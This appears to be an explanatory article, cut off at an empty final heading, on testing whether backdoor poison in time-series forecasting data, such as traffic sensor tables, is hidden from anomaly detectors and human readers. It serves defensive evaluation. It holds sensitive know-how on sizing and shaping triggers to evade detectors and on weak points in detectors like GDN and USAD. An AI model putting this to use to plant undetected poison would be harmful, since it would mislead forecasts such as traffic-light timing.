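# Anomaly detection as a test of whether poisoned training data is hidden, and its limits when people cannot read the data

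## What is poisoned training data, and what does it mean for the poison to be hidden?

Data poisoning means changing part of a training set so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Attackers usually want the changes to go unnoticed, so researchers who study these attacks try to measure how well hidden the changes are. With photographs or text, they can ask people to look for the changes. Time series are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as traffic counts or electricity loads. Some researchers argue that people cannot see the changes in this kind of data, and they run anomaly detectors instead. An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and scores how far new data departs from it. If it can hardly tell the altered points from the untouched ones, the researchers call the poison stealthy.

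### A traffic forecaster and its training data

Suppose a city trains a model to forecast road traffic an hour ahead and uses the forecasts to time its traffic lights. The model learns from past sensor readings, some of which an outsider has altered. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) use much the same case to motivate *BACKTIME*, their study of poisoned forecasters, and run many of their experiments on public data from California. Caltrans, the state transport department, collects real-time readings from nearly 40,000 freeway sensors, according to its page *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*. One data set from this system, PEMS03, holds the readings of 358 sensors over 26,208 five-minute steps, or 91 days.

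This kind of data is a multivariate time series, a table with one row for each time step and one column, or channel, for each variable. Here, each channel holds the traffic counts from one sensor. A forecaster takes the most recent rows, the history window, and predicts the rows that follow, the forecast window. Lin and colleagues make both windows 12 steps long, so the forecaster uses one hour of traffic to predict the next.

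Nobody has to label the training examples, because the right answer for each history window is the hour of readings that follows it in the table. The trainer slides a frame of 24 rows along the table, one step at a time, and each position yields one training example. Neighbouring examples share 23 of their 24 rows, so a single altered reading appears in 24 examples. For a longer stretch, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the count as L + H + k − 1, where L and H are the lengths of the history and forecast windows and k is the number of consecutive altered steps. The altered stretches in Lin and colleagues' experiments last 11 steps, just under an hour, so each appears in 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 training examples.

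This makes published poisoning rates easy to misread. Lin and colleagues poison 3% of the time steps in 30% of the channels, but the 3% counts only the moments around which the attacker places an altered stretch. Each stretch is 11 steps long, so up to a third of all time steps contain an altered reading in some channel, and up to a tenth of all the readings in the table are false. Both figures are lower where stretches overlap. The average training example overlaps with about one altered stretch.

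### Backdoors, triggers and target patterns

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model, which its owner can usually notice from ordinary performance figures. Others want to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as it should.

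In the traffic case, the trigger might be 20 minutes of slightly unusual counts from a few dozen sensors. The target pattern is the forecast the attacker wants the trigger to produce, such as a surge of cars that never comes. To set off the backdoor later, the attacker must also get the trigger into the live readings. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions doing this by tampering with a few sensors, spoofing their readings in transit or compromising a data feed upstream.

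Backdoor poisoning began with image classifiers. NIST credits the first such attack to BadNets, a 2017 paper whose authors added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the class. An image and its label are separate things, and the attacker can falsify the label without drawing anything further on the picture. (In the "clean-label" variants the attacker cannot touch the labels at all, and typically needs more poisoned examples to succeed.)

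A forecasting model learns to predict later values of the same series, so an attacker has no separate label to flip. To make the model predict a surge after a trigger, the attacker has to write the surge into the training data, either directly after the trigger or a little later. Lin and colleagues did this in BackTime, the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting, using a trigger four time steps long and a target pattern of seven.

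The attacker cannot leave the target pattern out of the training data. Obioma and colleagues prove this for models trained to minimise squared error. With unlimited data, such a model learns the average future for each history. After a trigger, its forecast therefore differs from the natural continuation by the average of what the attacker added to the futures that follow similar triggers. If those additions average to zero, the model learns no backdoor of this kind. So the attacker has to add both a trigger and a target pattern to the traffic table, and hide both.

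Poisoned data also includes many altered examples that do not teach the model the backdoor. The seven steps of the target pattern are the answer in some training examples and part of the history in later ones. Of the 34 examples that overlap a stretch of 11 altered steps, only one has the whole trigger in its history window and the whole target pattern in its forecast window. Six more have the whole trigger and part of the pattern. The other 27 contain altered readings but do not pair the whole trigger with any of the target pattern. Lin and colleagues count an example towards the backdoor only if its history contains the complete trigger, and weight it by how much of the target pattern its forecast window contains. Anyone testing whether a detector finds the poison must also first decide which points or windows count as poisoned.

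One attack does not write the target into the series. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim gives its data and model design to an outside training service run by the attacker. The attacker can then replace the answer inside individual training examples during training. The victim's own table stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the poison.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on backdoors use the word for quite different properties, often without marking the switch.

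Hidden can mean that the changes are small. Lin and colleagues cap the trigger at 0.2 standard deviations of the training data and the target pattern at 0.4. But an attacker working in real time cannot know what the sensors are about to record, so the caps apply to the distance from the last untouched reading before the trigger. If traffic climbs steeply during those 55 minutes, the false readings stay near the old level, and the gap between them and the true readings can grow well past the cap.

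"Hidden" can also mean that the trained model stays accurate on clean inputs. On PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting models, Lin and colleagues report a mean absolute error (the average size of the forecast error) of 17.27 after clean training and 18.23 after poisoning. Xiang and colleagues report an average change of less than 1% for their attack. An owner who checks only accuracy on clean inputs would have little reason to suspect poisoning. But this sense of "hidden" describes only the model, and someone who opened the training file might still find the poison at once.

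The remaining meaning, and the one used here, is that the poison is hidden in the file itself. An observer who does not know where the attacker tampered with the file cannot tell the poisoned data from clean data. Whether poison is hidden in this sense always depends on the observer or detector, because one method may easily separate data that another cannot.

All three senses of "hidden" appear in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the forecasting attack so that the target pattern can appear after a delay. The attack limits the size of its changes "to preserve stealthiness". The paper also describes the attack as stealthy because forecasts outside the target pattern stay accurate. Under the heading of stealthiness, it reports that an anomaly detector scored close to chance on the poisoned data. Each of these claims may well be true, but none of them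 implies another.

The best evidence that poison can be hidden in one respect but not in another comes from images. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten backdoor attacks on four image data sets and measured the traces in the pictures, in the network's internal representations of them, and in its parameters. No family of attacks left only faint traces in all three. WaNet, which warps images, and BppAttack, which coarsens their colours, changed the pictures very little but often left clear traces inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues use "latent" stealthiness to mean that a backdoored system is hard to tell from a benign one under any relevant inspection, which is what an attacker really wants. They argue that nobody can observe this, because no finite set of checks covers every possible way of inspecting a system, but researchers can measure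 each kind of trace separately.

In their results, BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time on one type of network, and the distance between triggered and clean images in the network's representations was 1.91. On another type, it succeeded only 3.47% of the time, and the distance was 0.022, which would count as much better hidden. A stealth score should therefore be reported with the attack's success rate, because an attack that fails to implant anything can still get an excellent score.

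Some work on backdoors hardly defines stealth. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven variants of attacks on vertical federated learning, in which several organisations, each with different facts about the same people, train one model together. Only two of the variants limit how far the altered data may stray from normal.

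### How to score a detector

A detector gives every point an anomaly score, which rises as the point departs from the patterns the detector has learned. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector then flags every point that scores above it and lets the rest through.

Suppose 10 of 100 points are poisoned, and at a given threshold the detector flags 6 poisoned points and 9 clean ones. Precision is the share of flagged points that are poisoned, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned points that are flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low, and here it is 0.48. The false positive rate is the share of clean points that are flagged, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

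The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random poisoned point scores above a random clean one. In a small example, it can be found by counting pairs. Ten poisoned and 90 clean points make 900 pairs. Suppose three poisoned points score above every clean point, three score below the 9 flagged clean points but above the other 81, and the last four each score below 45 clean points. The clean point then scores higher in 3 × 9 + 4 × 45 = 207 pairs and the poisoned point in the other 693, so the AUC is 693/900, or 0.77.

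| Measure | Calculation | This detector | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6 of 15 flagged points | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 6 of 10 poisoned points | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| F1 score | 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| False positive rate | 9 of 90 clean points | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 693 of 900 pairs | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate at a 10% false positive rate | 6 of 10 poisoned points | 0.60 | 0.10 |

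For the first four measures, "blind guessing" means flagging 15 of the 100 points at random.

The F1 score is the measure most likely to mislead, because the score you can get by guessing rises with the share of poisoned points. With 10 poisoned points in 100, a detector that flags everything gets 0.18, which is about the best that guessing can do. With 50 in 100, flagging everything gets 0.67 and tossing a coin for each point gets 0.50. So an F1 score near 0.5 is fairly good when 10 points in 100 are poisoned, but no better than a coin toss when 50 are. A score of 0 means the detector flagged no poisoned points at the threshold used, though a lower threshold might have caught several.

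Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of poison, so the AUC is the safer of the two measures to compare across data sets. However, it averages over the whole ranking. Suppose a different detector scores five of the ten poisoned points above every clean point and the other five below every clean point. The poisoned point scores higher in half of the 900 pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing. Yet the five highest-scoring points are all poisoned, and anyone who checked the top of the list would find them immediately.

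The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate reveals cases like this one. The tester first sets the share of clean data that the detector may wrongly flag, often 1% or less because a person has to follow up every alarm, and then measures how much of the poison the detector finds within that limit. The detector with an AUC of 0.5 finds half of the poison with no false alarms.

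## Why can people not judge a time series by eye?

Lin and colleagues argue that human judgement is not a reliable measure of whether a change to a time series is stealthy. They say that analysing a time series often takes specialist knowledge, such as financial expertise for share prices, which makes changes harder for people to spot than in pictures or text. They use anomaly detectors instead, because a trigger that was not stealthy would differ markedly from the original data and show up as an anomaly. In a table comparing kinds of backdoor attack, they tick "human unreadability" for every attack on time series but not for attacks on images or text. They do not test these claims, and none of the experiments they report involves human readers.

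The need for specialist knowledge only weakly supports the conclusion. It rules out the general public, but traffic departments employ specialists. If the specialists also fail, a detector won't necessarily do better.

Other researchers have judged time series by eye. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), which deals with models that classify series, measures the size of its triggers but also plots the clean and altered signals together. The researchers judged their own triggers imperceptible and criticised two older kinds, one for a block of high variation at the start of the signal and the other for a "suspicious sawtooth effect". People can therefore notice some patterns in a time series, but these researchers had the clean signal for comparison, which someone inspecting a poisoned file does not have.

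### How well people spot changes in a plot

The most direct evidence comes from a psychology experiment in *Change detection under autocorrelation* (Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey, 2012), in which 50 people played a trainee flood engineer. Each person saw 60 plots, each showing 50 hours of water levels, and judged whether the level had risen permanently, as it had in half of them. The researchers varied the autocorrelation, which is how strongly each reading resembles the one before it. With no autocorrelation, people found 72% of the rises and raised false alarms on 6% of the plots without one. With strong autocorrelation (a coefficient of 0.8), they found 77% of the rises but raised false alarms on 24% of the plots without one. Under the usual assumption that judgements contain normally distributed noise, their AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.85.

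Autocorrelation causes false alarms because random jumps take time to fade. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, four fifths of a jump remains after one hour and about a third after five hours, so a random jump can look like the start of a flood. Traffic counts have the same property, since a busy five-minute period usually follows another. In a second experiment, 70 students judged plots with more complicated patterns of autocorrelation. They found between 68% and 74% of the rises and raised false alarms on 3% to 14% of the other plots.

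Part of the difficulty comes from the data rather than from people's judgment. Speekenbrink and colleagues also ran a statistical model that took autocorrelation into account. Across both experiments, it detected 92.3% of the rises but also reported a rise in 15.8% of the plots that had none. The answers of 108 of the 120 participants were best fitted by a simple rule in which a person draws a step through the data by eye and checks whether it is larger than the usual variation. On series like these, the rule performed almost as well as the statistical model.

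People therefore did fairly well, but the task was much easier than finding poison. The rises averaged about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the noise and lasted to the end of the plot. Participants also knew that each plot contained at most one change and that any change would be upward. An altered stretch in Lin and colleagues' traffic data lasts only 55 minutes and may go up, down or both.

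Readers also disagree with each other, so one reader's judgment is poor evidence of what people in general can see. Speekenbrink and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Jones, Weinrott and Vaught, in which people judged real series. Agreement between the judges was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and on average they missed 48% of the changes and raised false alarms 33% of the time. These error rates may overstate people's mistakes, because the correct answers came from a statistical test that could have missed real changes in such short series. Steyvers and Brown, in *Prediction and Change Detection*, found that some people see too many changes in a sequence and others too few.

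Practice helps people detect changes in a time series, but unevenly. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), each participant judged 20 sequences of ten periods, all produced by the same system. Performance improved with experience on average, but it improved significantly in some of the 12 systems and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Someone who inspects training data gets almost no feedback, because nobody points out the alterations they missed.

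The best evidence that people can judge a time series by eye comes from an online game. In *What do humans perceive in asset returns?*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2014) showed players two moving price charts. One replayed real market prices, and the other used the same price changes in random order. Players picked the chart they thought was real and learned immediately whether they were right. Between 55 and 58 people played on each of eight data sets, and they did better than chance on all of them. Based on the published scores, the share of correct answers ranged from 53% for corn prices to 82% for an index of smaller American companies.

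Feedback probably explains much of this success. On corn prices, players got 51% right in the first fifth of their guesses and 59% in the last fifth. They improved on seven of the eight data sets, but on corporate bonds they fell from 79% to 59%. One player reported that telling the charts apart was "impossible" at first and later often took less than a second. By contrast, Keogh and Kasetty asked 12 business-school professors in 2003 to sort six sequences into real share prices and random ones. The professors, who had only one figure to look at and no chance to learn, got 55.6% right, which is not significantly better than guessing.

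The game became harder when Hasanhodzic and colleagues replaced the shuffled chart with an artificial one that matched the real data's mean, variance and autocorrelation. Players then clearly beat chance on only five of the eight data sets. The whole chart was still artificial, whereas a poisoned traffic series is mostly real.

### Clinicians and altered heartbeats

Researchers have slightly altered electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, so that a trained model misclassifies them. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Like poisoned training data, they have to escape notice, but they are given to a model after it has been trained.

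Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, altered recordings so that a neural network changed its diagnosis on 74% of those it had originally classified correctly. Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in heart rhythm, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they put both recordings in the same diagnostic class in 246.5 pairs. They next tried to pick out the altered recording in 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time when the recordings were altered by a standard method, which leaves square steps that no heart produces. With a smoothed version of the method, they were right 62% of the time (65% for the rhythm specialist and 59% for the other clinician), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

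Expertise clearly helps against crude tampering, but smoothing removed most of the advantage. Detection also depends on what clinicians are looking for. They will pass nearly all the altered recordings if they are asking what condition each one shows, but will catch some if they are asking which of two recordings someone has altered. However, there were only two readers, and both had the original next to the altered version.

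People can also see that one time series is more altered than another if they have normal examples to look at. *TSFool* (2022) describes two tests in which 65 volunteers saw altered heartbeats plotted among ordinary ones. In the first, they saw two versions of the same heartbeat, altered by different methods, and chose the one that fitted in better. On each of seven questions, between 51 and 60 volunteers chose the version made by the same method. In the second, they decided whether an altered heartbeat looked more like its true class or the class the model had mistaken it for. Most chose the true class on five of the seven questions and the model's mistaken class on the other two. Neither test had the volunteers judge whether a heartbeat was fake.

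In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten graduate-level students judged both altered and unaltered sequences from two simulated control tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. They could distinguish two kinds of altered sequence from the unaltered ones, but not a third kind, the "illusory" attacks of the title. Because only ten people took part, their failure is weak evidence that nobody could see the difference.

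### Why poison in a traffic table is hard to see

One cause, according to Lin and colleagues, is that reading a time series takes specialist knowledge. Readers do need to know what a normal series looks like, but for many series there is no agreed answer. Han and colleagues note that people read electrocardiograms by coarse features such as the interval between beats and the shape of the P wave, a small bump before each beat. A square step looks wrong because it matches none of these features. Traffic counts have no comparable set of features. In Hasanhodzic and colleagues' game, the real chart tended to be smoother in some data sets and spikier in others, and the smoothness of the real data also varied over time. A reader would therefore have to learn what is normal for each sensor.

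Natural noise is one of several other difficulties that a traffic engineer would face as much as anyone else. Real series are full of small, rapid fluctuations, and Lin and colleagues shape their triggers to fluctuate in a similar way. They also cap the trigger at 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the daily rise and fall of traffic. Clean plots contain wobbles too, so a reader who notices one can't tell from that alone whether the series is poisoned.

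Ordinary recording faults make it even harder to judge a time series by eye. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* reports that noise causes errors for clinicians as well as for automated readers. A 2026 review, *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, lists movement, a drifting baseline, poor electrode contact and misplaced leads among the faults that can change the shape of a recording. An odd shape usually comes from a fault or an unusual day, so it is weak evidence of tampering.

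The amount of data is also a problem. Lin and colleagues use 60% of each data set for training. For PEMS03, which has 358 sensors and covers 91 days, that is about 19,500 plots if each shows one sensor for one day. At ten seconds a plot, one person would need 54 hours to look at them all. The attack leaves 70% of the sensors unchanged, so about 13,700 of the plots are clean. A reader with the false alarm rates from the flood experiment would wrongly flag between 800 and 3,300 of them. The flood plots were a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide, but even 800 false alarms would mean a lot of wasted checking.

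The scale of the plot also affects what a reader sees. If a plot 1,000 pixels wide shows one day of five-minute readings, an altered stretch of 11 readings is about 38 pixels wide. If it shows a week, the stretch shrinks to five or six pixels. If it shows all 91 days, each column of pixels covers about 26 readings, and the whole stretch falls within one or two columns. Zooming in widens the stretch but hides the surrounding days, which a reader needs in order to judge whether a bump at half past eight is unusual. One extreme reading can also stretch the vertical scale and flatten everything else on the plot.

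Some changes are visible only when channels are compared. Suppose two sensors stand a mile apart on the same road with no exit between them. Cars that pass the first sensor reach the second a minute or two later, so a surge at the first should also appear at the second. If an attacker adds a surge to only one of the series, each curve may look normal, and only the mismatch between them reveals the change. Someone who knew the road could check this pair, but 358 sensors make 63,903 pairs, and plotting one channel at a time shows none of these relations. A detector that models the links between channels could in principle do better than a person, which is a stronger reason for using one than the need for expertise.

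Plots are still useful for finding changes that are local and large, such as a sensor stuck at one value, a sudden jump in level or the square steps that the clinicians caught. Looking at a few hundred plots takes little effort and can reveal a crude attack, although it cannot show that a file is clean.

A detector's failure to find the poison also doesn't show that a person would miss it. The poster *Perceiving the arrow of time* reports experiments in which people judged whether a series was running forwards or backwards. Their pattern of answers differed significantly from the patterns of three machine algorithms, though the researchers thought people might be using something close to the researchers' simple heuristic. People and algorithms can fail on different examples, so testing with detectors doesn't replace testing with people.

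### What a proper human test looks like

Researchers who work with images do test whether people can spot poisoned data. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid triggers in artificial images of the kind that developers add to small training sets. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick the poisoned image from each group of five, with 200 groups for each of three data sets. Participants picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time on average, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. The rate for each data set was between 79.45% and 80.78%.

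This is good evidence that people could not see these triggers. The participants knew that every group contained a poisoned image, they had some idea what to look for, and the score for guessing was known in advance. If all 20 judged all 200 groups, each data set yielded 4,000 answers, enough to estimate the result to within about 1.2 percentage points. The evidence is weaker because Xiang, Zhao and colleagues report no positive control, an obvious change planted to check that the participants could find anything at all. The task may also have been harder than it would be with photographs, because artificial images contain flaws that can mask a trigger.

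The result also complicates Lin and colleagues' contrast between images and time series. People can read a picture of a car, yet these readers did no better than chance at finding the poisoned one. Familiar data makes a human test easier to run, but people may still fail it.

The same test would be easy to run on traffic data. Each question would show five plots from the same sensor at the same time of day, four clean and one containing a trigger and its target pattern. Readers would first study clean data from that sensor, as the detectors do. Half of the readers would be traffic engineers, to measure how much expertise matters. Some questions would contain an obvious change, as a positive control. If readers found the obvious changes but picked the poisoned plot only about 20% of the time, as they would by guessing, that would be some evidence that people cannot see the poison, at least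 for that attack and that way of plotting.

The testers could also vary the size of the change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that did this with images. The researchers recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 images, altered at various strengths or not at all. Participants first saw a heavily altered example and a barely altered one, then judged each image by itself. A version for time series would show how large a trigger must be before people can see it, which is more useful than just labelling it "stealthy". The testers could vary the number of days and channels in each plot as well, to find out how much of the difficulty comes from the display.

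If readers saw two plots instead of five, one poisoned and one clean, each chosen at random, their share of correct answers would be their AUC, which is directly comparable with a detector's. Researchers could then score detectors on the same windows to see whether they outperform people. The clinicians' 62% is not quite an AUC, because they saw matched pairs, which makes the task easier.

Asking readers to choose between plots still overstates how well they would detect poisoning in practice, because they know that one of the plots is poisoned, while someone inspecting a real file doesn't know whether it contains any poison. To test that case, researchers would have to give readers whole tables, some of them clean, and count both the altered stretches they find and the clean stretches they wrongly flag.

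### Vision-language models as readers

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input and answers in words, so it can read a plot much as a person does. It could also check 19,500 plots, a task that would tire a person. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a two-stage method. First, a simpler visual model marks suspicious intervals on a plotted series. The vision-language model then receives the plot and the list of marked intervals, and is told to drop those that fit the overall trend and add any that the simpler model missed. It returns the final intervals with a confidence level and a description of what looks wrong.

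Without special training, these models have been unreliable at reading time series. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) reports that open and commercial models performed inconsistently and often unstably on earlier benchmarks. *AnomSeer* (2026) attributes the unreliability to a lack of built-in knowledge about time series, and says the models rely on coarse rules of thumb and do poorly at detailed analysis. Both papers give a model extra training so that it can explain anomalies as well as locate them. The weakness may not last, since some of the early work used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and much stronger models have come out since.

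A more capable model would still have some of the same difficulties as people. If it is given only a picture, it sees only what the scale of the plot reveals, and it cannot check relations with channels that the plot leaves out. In the 2025 method, the model is also instructed to look for spikes, level shifts and abrupt changes, which a careful attacker avoids. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving the models the same five-plot test as the engineers, with the underlying numbers available in one version and only the picture in the other.

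## How does the anomaly-detection test work?

Lin and colleagues tested BackTime's poisoned data in five steps:

1. Split the series into a training set (60% of the time steps), a validation set (20%) and a test set (20%), and poison only the training set.
2. Train an anomaly detector on the test set, which is still clean.
3. Run the detector on the poisoned training set, so that every time step gets an anomaly score.
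4. Label the altered time steps as positives and the rest as negatives.
5. Compute the AUC and the F1 score, and compare them with what guessing would achieve.

Later papers follow this outline but differ in the details, which can change the result substantially even when the detector and the poison are the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the ten readings below come from one traffic sensor, and an attacker has replaced readings 5 and 6 with a trigger and readings 7 and 8 with a target pattern, a small surge. A detector trained on clean data produces its own version of the series, called the reconstruction. The difference between the readings and the reconstruction is the error, which serves as the anomaly score.

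| Reading | Status | Recorded count | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | Clean | 98 | 102 | 4 |
| 3 | Clean | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 4 | Clean | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| 5 | Trigger | 106 | 108 | 2 |
| 6 | Trigger | 115 | 110 | 5 |
| 7 | Target pattern | 119 | 112 | 7 |
| 8 | Target pattern | 123 | 114 | 9 |
| 9 | Clean | 113 | 116 | 3 |
| 10 | Clean | 110 | 118 | 8 |

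Four altered readings and six clean ones make 24 pairs. The error for reading 5 is larger than two of the clean errors, for reading 6 larger than four, for reading 7 larger than five, and for reading 8 larger than all six. The altered reading therefore has the larger error in 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 17 pairs, and the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. Squaring the errors would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

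### USAD: two autoencoders trained against each other

*USAD* (Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built to monitor computer systems at Orange, the French telecoms company. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short code and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should rebuild normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. But it also rebuilds an anomaly that is close to normal data fairly well, so small anomalies get low scores.

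USAD is designed to fix this with two autoencoders, AE1 and AE2, which share the part that compresses the data. Both learn to rebuild windows (short stretches of the series covering all channels) of clean data. AE2 also receives the windows that AE1 has rebuilt. Training adjusts AE1 to bring AE2's output on these closer to the original window, and adjusts AE2 to move that output further away. On the nth pass through the data, ordinary rebuilding has a weight of 1/n and these opposing goals have a weight of 1 − 1/n, so the first pass is all rebuilding and by the tenth the opposing goals have 90% of the weight. This is meant to make small departures from normal data produce larger errors.

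The anomaly score of a window W is

A(W) = α‖W − AE1(W)‖ + β‖W − AE2(AE1(W))‖, with α + β = 1.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences across all readings in the window. The first term is the error after AE1 rebuilds the window, and the second is the error after AE2 rebuilds AE1's version. A larger β makes the detector more sensitive. On data from a small water treatment plant, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased true detections from 34,028 to 35,616 but also doubled false alarms from 299 to 604.

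USAD should notice changes that are large or that affect much of a window, but a small trigger can get lost in the sum of squared errors. A ten-step window of PEMS03 has 3,580 readings, and a four-step trigger in 107 of the 358 channels alters 428 of them. If each altered reading is 0.2 standard deviations from the true one, and USAD's ordinary error is 0.3 standard deviations per reading (an assumed figure), the ordinary errors contribute about 322 to the sum and the trigger adds about 17, or 5%. The difference between a quiet night and a busy morning could easily be bigger than that. Six steps of a target pattern in the same channels, with each reading 0.4 standard deviations from the true one, would add about 103, or 32%, so USAD has a much better chance of finding the target pattern than the trigger.

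### GDN: forecasts from related channels

The other detector is the Graph Deviation Network (GDN). *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) tested it on two water systems. GDN learns a list of numbers describing each channel and links each channel to those with the most similar lists. It then forecasts each channel's next reading from recent readings of that channel and those linked to it. Deng and Hooi used the last five readings and 15 or 30 links per channel.

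For channel i at time t, with s as the recorded value and ŝ as the forecast, the score takes three steps:

- Err_i(t) = |s_i(t) − ŝ_i(t)|
- a_i(t) = (Err_i(t) − median_i) / IQR_i
- A(t) = the largest a_i(t) over all channels

The second step puts the channels on a common scale, using the median and interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values) of each channel's errors. A moving average then smooths A(t). *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) points out that one badly wrong channel is enough to flag the whole time step, because the score is a maximum.

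GDN should detect readings that look normal by themselves but do not fit the related channels. In Deng and Hooi's example from a water distribution system, an attacker sent false flow-sensor readings that stayed within the sensor's normal range. But GDN had learned that flow rises when a certain valve opens, so when the reported flow rose, it forecast a change in the valve's status. The status did not change, and the large forecast error raised the alarm. The valve had the highest score, although the false readings came from the flow sensor.

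The same maximum makes GDN poor at detecting small changes spread over many channels. Suppose each channel in PEMS03 has an unusually large error 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the 358 channels will then have a large error in 97% of time steps. Real channels are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Poison that adds a little to the errors of 107 channels may hardly change the maximum. An average over channels would detect this kind of poison better but would be worse at finding a single faulty sensor.

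The scaling can also make poison harder to detect. Deng and Hooi chose the median and interquartile range because a few extreme errors hardly affect them, but BackTime can alter up to a third of the readings in each channel it attacks. If the tester calculates the interquartile range from the poisoned series, the altered readings can widen it, which lowers the scores of the poisoned channels.

USAD scores each window separately and GDN scores each time step from the few readings before it, so neither detector checks for repeated patterns. BackTime writes the same target shape into the same channels hundreds of times, which is much more suspicious than any one copy. Obioma and colleagues compared the planted target patterns within each attacked channel, after removing differences in level, and found a median correlation of 1.000 on every data set. In clean traffic and weather data, stretches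 one day apart had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4.

### Which readings count as poisoned

The tester has to decide whether the trigger, the target pattern or both count as positives. Liu and colleagues label only the time steps with triggers as anomalies. Lin and colleagues describe the task as finding "modified segments", without specifying which of the altered steps they label. The errors in the worked example give very different results under different rules:

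| Positives | Negatives | Pairs won | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target pattern | Clean readings | 17 of 24 | 0.71 |
| Trigger | Clean readings and target pattern | 6 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Trigger | Clean readings (target pattern left out) | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| Target pattern | Clean readings and trigger | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |

If only the trigger counts as a correct detection, a high score on the target pattern counts as a false alarm, even though the pattern is part of the poison. Counting both is closer to what a defender needs, because finding either part would help someone inspecting a file. Reporting separate results for the trigger and the target pattern as well would show which of them exposes the attack.

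The choice of data raises a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues test their own attack, BadTime, on inputs that contain a trigger but not the target pattern, because the victim's file never contains that pattern. They test BackTime on a series that contains both. This difference follows from how the attacks work, but it means the scores measure different things. BackTime was easier to detect on several data sets, which may be partly because the tested series included its target pattern.

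### Time steps, windows and channels

A score often covers several time steps, even when each label covers only one. With a window of ten steps, one altered reading affects ten USAD scores, and an altered stretch of 11 steps affects 20. If the tester assigns each score to the last step of its window, the scores for the nine clean steps after the stretch are also partly based on poisoned readings. GDN's moving average similarly spreads the effect of an altered reading over several scores.

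The worked example shows how this can lower the AUC. If each score is the average of an error and the two before it, scores exist only for readings 3 to 10. On those eight readings, the original errors give an AUC of 10/16, or 0.63. The averaged scores give 9/16, or 0.56, because the averages for readings 9 and 10 include high errors from the target pattern.

One remedy is to label whole windows, as Audibert and colleagues do, counting a window as anomalous if any point in it is. This removes the spillover but greatly increases the share of positives. BackTime poisons PEMS03 at about 470 moments in a training set of about 15,700 steps. If the altered stretches never overlapped, triggers would occupy 12% of the time steps, and triggers and target patterns together would occupy 33%. About 60% of ten-step windows would contain at least one altered step. A detector that flagged everything would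 get an F1 score of 0.21 if only trigger steps counted as positives, 0.50 if target patterns counted too, and 0.75 if whole ten-step windows were labeled, so testers should also report the share of positives.

The length of the window affects what a detector can find. Audibert and colleagues tried windows of 5 to 100 steps on the water treatment data and got the best result with 10. They note that a long window can hide a short anomaly. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* uses GDN with a window of 500 steps, a hundred times the length that Deng and Hooi used, so two tests that both use GDN can have quite different detectors.

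A detector can also score each channel separately, which helps when an attack leaves most channels unchanged. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 backdoor defences to forecasting. Defences that filtered out whole training windows gave little protection, which the researchers attribute to the unchanged channels dominating each window's score. When they applied a distance measure to each channel of poisoned weather data, the values differed sharply between clean and poisoned channels. A detector can therefore perform near chance on whole time steps even when individual channels differ clearly. But if each channel is labelled separately, the detector in Deng and Hooi's water example would get no credit for pointing to the valve, even though the false flow readings caused its alarm.

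### Setting the threshold

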